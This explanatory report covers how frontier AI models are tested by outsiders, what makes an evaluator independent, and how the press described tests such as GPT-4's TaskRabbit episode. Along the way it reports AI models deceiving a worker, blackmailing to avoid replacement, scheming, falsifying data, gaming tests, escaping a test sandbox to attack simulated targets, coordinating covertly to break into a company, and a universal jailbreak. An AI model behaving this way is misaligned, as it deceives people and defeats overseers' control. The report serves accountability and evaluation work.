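# Who counts as an external party in AI safety testing, and how the press has described company-led tests

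## Who tests an AI model before it is released?

Before an AI company releases a new model, it tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and the largest companies usually let some outsiders test it too. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described choosing systems likely to match or beat the best general abilities so far, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide.

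An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it doing. The simplest kind is a list of questions with known answers. Tests of frontier models increasingly resemble a work assignment, in which the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal. The software that connects the model to its tools and lets it retry after mistakes is called the harness. The score can depend heavily on the harness, on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model may use, and on which successes count, so it matters who makes those choices. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when UK AISI raised the token limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59%. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit research institute in California, first estimated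 that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from gaming the test.

In a red-team exercise, people or programs play the attacker. UK AISI has experts either ask a model for help with the known steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Much red-teaming looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

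The developer reports on this testing in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. The card usually contains the developer's own test results, summaries of what outsiders found, and a description of the safeguards. The developer writes the card, so most of what the public first reads about the outsiders' work is in the developer's words.

### One model, from first tests to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed enough to show where outsiders came in.

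OpenAI first tested Astra internally. The model had to pass a set of alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) before OpenAI's staff could use it, at first under restrictions. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser, and were told not to help it. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company's own rules call Critical.

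Outside organizations designed some of the tests that OpenAI ran. In one, designed by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model studies 5,000 variants of a virus's outer shell and predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. OpenAI uses the test as a stand-in for more dangerous kinds of biological design. Astra scored 0.528, below the provisional warning threshold of 0.600, which OpenAI set after taking expert advice.

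Other outsiders ran tests themselves. Irregular, a commercial security firm, gave Astra 226 challenges that involved hacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested what Astra knows and can do in biology. Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in outside content. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to get past the safeguards, and they could see more than a customer can, including which layer had blocked an attempt. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

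UK AISI found behaviour in Astra that one of OpenAI's own tests had not. OpenAI had placed an off-limits target beside some extremely hard hacking problems to see whether Astra would cheat, and Astra never attacked it. UK AISI used a different design, a simulated hacking test in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra left the test and took malicious actions against simulated outside targets. Across the tests, these actions included inventing fake identities to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more plainly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be fake, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published.

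Sometimes outsiders review a company's testing method instead of running tests themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the clearest example, from the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could turn it into. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to repeat that, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for rejecting the suggestions it didn't adopt.

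Outsiders can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In late July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that act on their own with tools) coordinated through a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reconstructed how agents stuck on an impossible task had looked for a way out and ended up working together. OpenAI wrote the planted-target test for Astra after the break-in. Anthropic responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs itself.

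### The kinds of tester

In-house teams did most of the testing of Astra. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, treats outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, never a replacement for it. Testing vendors are commercial firms that sell test environments or testing work to developers. One such vendor, Irregular, specialises in hacking and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic.

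METR is the best-known nonprofit in the field. It most recently evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Under an unpaid agreement, METR (2026) examined how far the model could automate AI research and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release.

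Apollo Research, a specialist organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned against relying on the apparently large improvement because the testing time was short and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. For comparison, UK AISI estimated in 2024 that its deepest level of testing could take several weeks.

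Government institutes also test AI models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, focusing on national security and public safety. It can draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. Its US counterpart is CAISI.

Rival developers test each other's models less often. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, using their own safety tests, but only on models already open to the public. Individual researchers at one company also probe systems in wide use. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a workshop about attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data or steal parts of a working commercial model. Carlini started out in conventional software security, which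 has rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. He found no such rules for AI models, so he wrote a paper and put it online.

Anyone who tests without an invitation usually has to wait for the model's release, but can then work quickly. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers tested Astra on 37 benchmarks to see how well it does without writing out its reasoning. It scored at least 98% on ten of them.

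| Kind of tester | Example | Who employs the testers | Who pays for the work | Who gives access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | OpenAI's security experts | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Testing vendor | Irregular | The vendor | The developer, as customer | The developer |
| Nonprofit | METR, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | METR; no fee from Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Specialist research organisation | Apollo Research, on Astra | Apollo | OpenAI offers pay to all its outside assessors; some decline | OpenAI |
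| Government institute | UK AISI | The British government | The British government | The developer |
| Rival developer | OpenAI and Anthropic, on each other | The rival | The rival | The company under test, or anyone once the model is public |
| Uninvited researcher | Independent tests after release | The researcher's own institution, if any | The same, or the researcher | Anyone who can buy access |

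### Why each side needs the other

Companies want outside testers partly for their expertise. A developer may employ few virologists and should not hold classified information about weapons. It may also be short of staff in the weeks before a release. The Frontier Model Forum calls outside work that meets either need "supplementation", and says it is less about checking the company's safety claims than about extending what its own staff can do. The forum's other two purposes do involve checking. In "confirmation", the outsider examines whether the company's tests were sound and support its conclusions. In "robustness", the outsider tries a different method to see whether the conclusions hold.

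Outside testing can also make a company's safety claims more credible. OpenAI says it protects against "self-confirmation" and builds trust. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at the 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that external testing by METR had produced findings consistent with its own.

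METR (2026) based its view of Mythos 5.1 mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR made its own judgment, but because much of its evidence came from Anthropic, the two organizations' conclusions were unlikely to be wholly independent, which limits how much their agreement adds.

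Outside testers usually depend on a model's owner, who decides whether they can test it before release and whether they see its private reasoning, a version without safeguards, or internal results. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often Astra recognized that it was being tested. UK AISI faced a more serious limit with GPT-5.5, because it could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Its red-teamers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own red-teaming confirmed the fix, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for this.

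All these arrangements are called external testing. In the Astra system card, OpenAI put the work of Gray Swan, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo and a government institute under the heading "External Evaluations", with small variations. Elsewhere OpenAI counts Irregular among its "external cybersecurity testing partners", a phrase that doesn't indicate a customer-supplier relationship. "Independent" is used about as loosely. At the 2024 workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI used "independent research" for a category that included projects OpenAI had funded. Testimonials on the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also draw on testing by outsiders. In one, a manager at the legal software company Harvey praises the model based on "our early testing". Someone who reads only that outsiders tested a model knows that people not employed by the developer had some contact with it, but not who paid them, how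 long they had, what they could see, or whether they were free to publish a bad result.

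## What makes an outside evaluator independent rather than merely external?

An external evaluator is an organisation legally separate from the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its tests. Legal separation is easy to check, but independence is harder to establish because it depends on what the evaluator could do if it found something the developer didn't want to hear. Standards bodies and accountants worked on this problem long before AI companies did, and their answers are useful for checking the definitions that developers and evaluators have since written for themselves.

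### What product testing and accounting require

A conformity assessment checks whether a product, claim or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary better known as ISO/IEC 17000, classifies these checks by the checker's relationship to what is being checked. In a first-party check, the provider does the checking itself. A second-party checker is someone with a user's interest in the thing being checked, such as a buyer. A third-party checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

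A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. In this vocabulary, checks by investors are also first-party. Checks by regulators and consumer groups are second-party because those bodies represent users.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It defines impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. Its definition of a third-party check requires independence but sets no condition about payment, so a manufacturer can pay a laboratory for third-party testing as long as it doesn't control the laboratory. Under the same definition, an AI testing firm that takes no orders from the developer would count as a third party even if it badly wants the developer to hire it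 again.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing compromises its judgment. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider who looked at its circumstances would have no cause to think its judgment compromised. An auditor who owns shares in a client is not independent in appearance, even if the audit is scrupulous. Investors can check an auditor's shareholdings, its fees and its staff's previous jobs, but not its state of mind.

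Someone reading an AI system card, like an investor reading audited accounts, has to judge the evaluator's independence from outside, but with less information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders generally assess AI models under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes don't name the evaluators. Without the contract terms, a reader can't judge independence in appearance.

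### How developers define outside testing

Frontier developers fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how those companies use outsiders, and sorts the work by whether it gives the developer confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation can go as far as rerunning the tests behind a company's result, such as a finding that a model falls just short of a danger threshold. Even then, the assessor works within the developer's framework, whereas in robustness work it can choose its own methods. Supplementation, such as designing a specialised test, may not involve judging the developer's claims at all.

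The report lists "independence of judgment" first among the qualities that effective assessments generally share. But the functions don't establish whether an assessor has it, and a contractor following the developer's instructions would count under supplementation. The Forum acknowledges that it hasn't matched its terms to the established vocabulary of testing, and says it plans to.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants others to adopt its terms. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, draw on these practices in a planned standard for testing AI. This is a reasonable suggestion because developers know a great deal about what works, but they would also benefit from a standard that resembled what they already do.

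In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside assessment. In "independent evaluations", outside teams use their own methods and draw their own conclusions about what a model can do. In methodology reviews, outsiders examine how OpenAI tested a model, as they did for gpt-oss. In the third kind, subject-matter experts probe the model. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a version that answers even harmful requests. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used their scores as one input to its own assessment. It listed red-teaming and its work with the British and American government institutes separately.

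OpenAI thus uses "independent" mainly to describe method. The contract excerpts it published with the post call the outside assessor "Supplier" and require OpenAI's written approval before the supplier publishes its work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment contingent on results. Even so, an evaluator could choose every method and reach its own conclusion, yet still need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling this arrangement independent, though it did publish the excerpts that make this criticism possible.

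OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is about whether test results are valid, although its subtitle includes the phrase "independent evaluations." In it, OpenAI also asks outsiders who measure its models' abilities to include at least one baseline run through Codex, its own coding agent. There is a good technical reason for this, since scores depend heavily on the harness, but the request moves one choice from the evaluator to the developer. Advice like this can make a test more accurate but less independent, though evaluators remain free to add other setups.

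### How evaluators define it

Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit research lab Transluce launched at an event in San Diego. Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the members as "leading independent AI evaluation organizations" and promises a new standard for independent evaluations. The speakers included staff of METR, SecureBio and AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to AEF-1 and that the standard covers independence, access and transparency.

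Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 in support of rules that payment must not depend on the result and that evaluators must be free to choose their methods. They also report that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure gives readers information they can use to judge an evaluator, which the confidential contracts do not. But it doesn't remove the conflict, and an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer could comply by saying so. The evaluators who wrote the standard also had an interest in it, because they were defining a title that their own network had already given them. The standard was therefore unlikely to exclude the network's members.

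*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most demanding of these proposals. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs AVERI and used to lead policy research at OpenAI. The other 47 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Several of these organisations could expect work or influence if auditing became normal. The paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

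The authors define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by outsiders, who verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that isn't public. A researcher who tests a released model through an ordinary account is therefore not auditing in this sense, however independent. A company's internal audit department isn't either, even if the company calls it independent because it is separate from the product teams.

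The authors also ultimately want more than tests of a single model, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. The public product might be well controlled while staff use a riskier version internally. The model might be safe in a chat window but unsafe once someone connects it to other tools. Or the company might protect its product well but its trade secrets badly, and a thief could then run the stolen model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

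### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's unverified claims.

AAL-1, limited assurance, is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its reasoning, switch some safeguards on and off, and see a little internal information, but takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring mismatch between policies and documents, but not deliberate concealment. A single organisation can do the work, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit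 costs $300,000 to $600,000.

An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers some of the company's wider practices. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model it examined is the one in use. This should expose sloppy work or a company that reports only its best results, but it could miss sophisticated fraud. Auditors would need accreditation, and rules would limit how much they depend on one client and how freely staff move between them and the developer. An audit at this level would cost an estimated $1 million or more.

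At AAL-3, or high assurance, the auditors work with the company for several years. They may examine any system or decision, look inside the models, and track how the company uses its computing power, so that it can't easily hide a major training run. They should detect most concealment. At this level, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from arms control. The auditors assume that a company with large resources is actively trying to deceive them. Several separately chosen teams carry out unannounced inspections, examine hardware for tampering and offer bounties to whistleblowers. The authors think it could be used, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China, and that governments would probably have to take part.

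In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. Their independence rules get stricter as the levels rise, so the audits that evaluators could already perform had the lightest rules, and the ban on payment by the developer applies only at a level that nobody had yet reached. They would prefer that the money come from other sources sooner, but a developer could choose and pay its auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 without breaking the rules.

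### Five questions to ask about any evaluator

ISO/IEC's definition focuses on control, the accountants' on visible ties, OpenAI's on choice of method, and Brundage and colleagues' on access and payment. Together they suggest a more practical definition: an independent evaluator is an external evaluator that can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without needing the developer's consent or being penalized. Five questions help show how closely an arrangement meets this definition.

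1. Who chose the question? An evaluator can do honest work on a question so narrow that no answer would trouble the developer.
2. Who ran the test? Whoever runs it decides how hard to push the model and which successes count.
3. Who paid? Even a flat fee gives the evaluator a reason to want the next contract.
4. Who controlled access? The developer can limit what an evaluator finds by limiting what it sees, and can refuse to let it back.
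5. Who could stop publication? If the developer can, outsiders can't tell a suppressed result from a test that never happened.

The table gives the usual answers for five generic arrangements. Particular contracts can change them.

| Arrangement | Who chose the question? | Who ran the test? | Who paid? | Who controlled access? | Who could stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
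| Contractor building a test range | Developer, as customer | Developer or contractor | Developer | Developer | Developer, under a typical confidentiality clause |
| Nonprofit using free model credits | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Donors, with credits from the developer | Developer | Developer, if the agreement gives it a veto |
| Rival company | Rival | Rival | Rival | Developer before release, nobody afterwards | The rival, and the developer if their agreement allows |
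| Government institute | Institute | Institute | Taxpayers | Developer, unless a law compels access | The government, and the developer if their agreement allows |

An in-house team is first-party under every definition. Contractors cause the most disagreement. Suppose a developer hires a firm to build a simulated computer network for a model to attack. Under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the work is first-party if the developer controls it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's account, it can be a third-party assessment, because designing a specialised test counts as supplementation. In OpenAI's scheme, the answer depends on who uses the network. An outside team that applied its own methods there would be doing an independent evaluation, but a test that OpenAI ran itself would fit none of the three kinds. Brundage and colleagues wouldn't call the building work an audit, since it verifies no claim, and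 they would want a strict boundary between it and any auditing by the same firm. A news report could call this contract outside testing or company testing, and a published definition would support either description.

METR, a nonprofit, does much better, but the definitions differ over whether its credits count as payment. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI lists credits among the compensation it offers assessors. Both descriptions are defensible. Tokens that METR spends on testing a company's model are close to being part of the access, since it can't test the model without running it. Tokens for general research and engineering are more like a donation, because they save METR money. METR discloses the tokens,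 so readers can decide how much they matter.

AVERI has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but takes credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In a pilot it reported in August 2026, AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure computing environment that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, from AVERI. AVERI used unpublished questions from an existing safety test, graded the answers itself and took no compensation for the work.

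So Google had little influence over the choice of question, the running of the test or the payment for it. It still supplied the model and the computing environment, and its own services helped to verify that the environment was secure. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and no safety score was made public. There is no sign that Google suppressed anything, since the partners had set out to demonstrate a method. But despite Google's limited influence, the public learned nothing about how safe the model was.

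A rival company is free of the developer's control, so its testing can qualify as third-party under ISO/IEC's definition, as long as it has no user interest in the model. If it owned shares in the developer, the same definitions would make its testing first-party. But a rival gains when its competitor looks bad, and when two companies test each other, each also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues welcome the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models as promising, but their requirement that auditors be free of commercial influence would stop either company from auditing the other.

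Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and they have some protection if a company dislikes the result. But a government that buys AI systems has an interest in them as a user, and ISO/IEC gives both regulators and government purchasing bodies as examples of second-party checkers. Governments may also want people to use AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues include government bodies among possible auditors but ask that auditors be free of political influence. An institute could meet that condition for some models and not for others, depending on what its ministers wanted.

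### Can a for-profit firm be independent?

Brundage and colleagues argue that private organisations should do most AI audits. They say most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt as quickly as the companies they would be auditing. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which will already regulate AI and use it for national security, and argue that private auditors would spread oversight among institutions with different weaknesses. In their plan, governments would still set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work. Private firms already examine confidential accounts on roughly these terms, and companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify products because customers avoid goods without a trusted mark.

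Most of these arguments support private auditors in general, including nonprofits. The case for allowing for-profit firms depends more on how many auditors are needed. The authors want the pool to grow fast and to include law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security by trying to break in. Auditing every leading developer at AAL-2 would cost a million dollars or more each time, which would be a lot to ask of donors. Commercial firms could also bring skills that the few existing nonprofits lack. The authors would require auditors to hold no direct financial stake in the company they audit, depend on no single client for a material share of revenue, and keep auditing separate from consulting.

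The strongest objection is that a firm which the developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it, even if the fee is the same whatever the firm finds, because the developer can hire someone else next time. The authors concede much of this. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to expose accounting fraud, as warnings about auditors that rely on a few large clients. They add that letting companies pick their auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay. In August, when someone asked who had paid for the Gemini pilot, Brundage was still discussing possibilities, according to MINT Research. These included a common industry-funded pool and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

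The objection to for-profit auditors is more about who selects them than about profit. If a regulator or a lottery assigned the auditor, the firm wouldn't lose its next job with the same developer over a harsh report. A nonprofit that takes no fee can face a similar pressure today, because it may fear losing access. Profit does add a temptation, since a commercial firm may hope to sell the developer other services, and separating auditing from consulting is meant to limit this. A for-profit firm can therefore qualify as independent, but it needs protection from losing work over a bad report, which it lacks if the developer can replace it at will.

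## How has the press described tests that AI companies run or commission?

Most people who hear about an AI safety test do so through the news, where the reporter may have half a sentence to explain who did the testing. No published study seems to have counted how often reporters call evaluators "independent", "external" or something else. Without such a count, selected coverage of a few prominent tests can show what kinds of mistakes reporters have made, but not how common they are.

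### What researchers have counted in AI news

In related work, researchers have measured how much AI news depends on companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford University, examined 760 articles about AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. About a third of the different sources in them came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government.

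These figures are old, and they cover all AI news rather than safety tests. Newer work has mostly measured other things. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used software to sort 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 by topic and tone. Coverage rose around major AI developments and policy discussions, and its tone was mostly neutral to positive. Articles about business were more positive than those about regulation and security. The researchers didn't count sources, so their study can't show whether reporters have come to rely on companies more or less since 2018.

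Reporters can reasonably rely on a developer's account of how it tested a model before release, since the developer may be the only party that can describe the test. But they then also depend on the developer to describe the testers.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a 98-page report. One passage described how GPT-4 got help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. GPT-4 asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

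An evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, designed and ran this test, not OpenAI. The team, which became METR in December 2023, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI gave ARC early access to the model and reported the results. It was also among the companies that gave the team free credits for its research on evaluations.

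Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker it was visually impaired* (2023) wrongly presented the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as part of OpenAI. The headline ended with "OpenAI test shows", and the article attributed the test to "the company's Alignment Research Center". The Independent's *‘No, I’m not a robot’* named ARC as the tester but didn't explain what it was, so readers couldn't tell whether it was a university laboratory, a contractor or part of OpenAI.

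Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* gave the best description. It called ARC "a non-profit" and said that Paul Christiano, who ran it, had previously led OpenAI's language model alignment team. It also reported that ARC had tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. A reader could correctly infer that the testers were outsiders with a personal connection to the company and limited access to the product.

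All three outlets relied on OpenAI's short account, and Vice warned that some of the details were unclear. The testers' own account, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, came later and is much less dramatic. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser by itself, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. GPT-4 started with login details for TaskRabbit, a false name, and an instruction to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee.

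GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the problem to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a note that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and asked if it was a robot. No one had told the model to lie at this point, and it came up with the excuse by itself. The worker solved a second puzzle, but the CAPTCHA expired before the answer arrived, and the researcher ended the test.

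The deception was real, but the headlines could leave readers thinking that GPT-4 had completed the whole task without help. ARC Evals wrote that the example drew "more attention than we anticipated", and in later tests the team stopped helping models that got stuck. The overall finding was that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Vice and Business Insider reported this finding, although Business Insider called it the company's assessment, and The Independent left it out.

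### Why METR said it had not audited GPT-4

Business Insider was wrong about who employed the testers, but a reader who concluded that OpenAI was in charge would have been nearly right. METR explained this in its 2024 post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which it wrote because some people had made the opposite mistake and taken it for an auditor. METR gave three reasons why it should not "be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude".

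METR worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the team couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI had admitted in its system card that the team would need both before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" about the released model's dangerous abilities.

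METR described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. An audit ends in a conclusion that others may rely on. Nobody could rely on these findings, because the testers weren't free to disclose them and OpenAI changed the model afterward.

In the TIME article *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Henshall (2024) quoted METR's policy director, Chris Painter, as saying that the evaluations weren't ready. Painter also said it made more sense to see METR's work with companies as a research collaboration than as external oversight. Henshall reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI for three years, and that METR made its staff sell any financial interests in companies that made the kinds of systems it tested.

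Henshall also included criticism from Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy argued that METR might be complicit in "safetywashing" by lending respectability to dangerous development through tests that couldn't guarantee safety. Companies had no obligation to give METR access, so it risked losing that access if it criticised them. Barnes largely accepted that this was a problem. She said METR was trying to put pressure on companies without losing the chance to test their models, and that it would be better if governments required access. The article gave readers a fairly accurate idea of METR's position.

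Shorter labels could still mislead. The magazine Asterisk called its interview with Barnes *Crash Testing GPT-4*, which might remind readers of car safety tests, with their settled procedures and published ratings. But when the interviewer asked at what point Barnes might tell a company it couldn't release a model, she said her team was "still thinking about how exactly this will work". Its provisional threshold was whether a model could plausibly copy itself if no human resisted.

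Many people working on AI safety apparently overestimated METR's role too, so it's hard to be very critical of reporters who did. In May 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* corrected a belief that seemed common among people in the field, that METR had continuing relationships with developers and saw their models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then.

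In November 2025 OpenAI described this period in more flattering terms, writing that it had supported "independent evaluations" of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. The evaluations may have been independent in OpenAI's sense of the word, but the ARC team had no right to disclose what it found. A reporter who accurately quoted OpenAI's phrase would still have given readers the wrong idea.

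In its list of publications, METR used the plainer term "external review" for more recent work, its assessments of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic designed, ran and paid for one of the best-known AI safety tests of 2025. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, Anthropic described a scenario in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

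Anthropic set up the scenario so that the model could either use the affair for blackmail or accept being replaced. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as sharing its values. Anthropic added that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The BBC's headline was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, and TechCrunch's was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*. Both outlets attributed the finding to Anthropic in their opening sentences, so readers could see that the company had tested its own model, and neither presented the test as an outside audit.

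The headlines were more misleading about what had happened. Someone who read only the TechCrunch headline could believe that real engineers had tried to switch off Claude and that it had threatened them. The BBC did report, further down in its article, that the model had faced a choice between blackmail and replacement. Readers might also have thought the problem was specific to Claude, but in June 2025 Anthropic published a similar experiment on 16 models from several developers, in which competitors' models also resorted to blackmail.

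Apollo Research, an outside organisation, had reached a harsher conclusion about an early version of the same model. It found that the model schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful to it that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic published this advice in the system card and said it had since dealt with the underlying problem.

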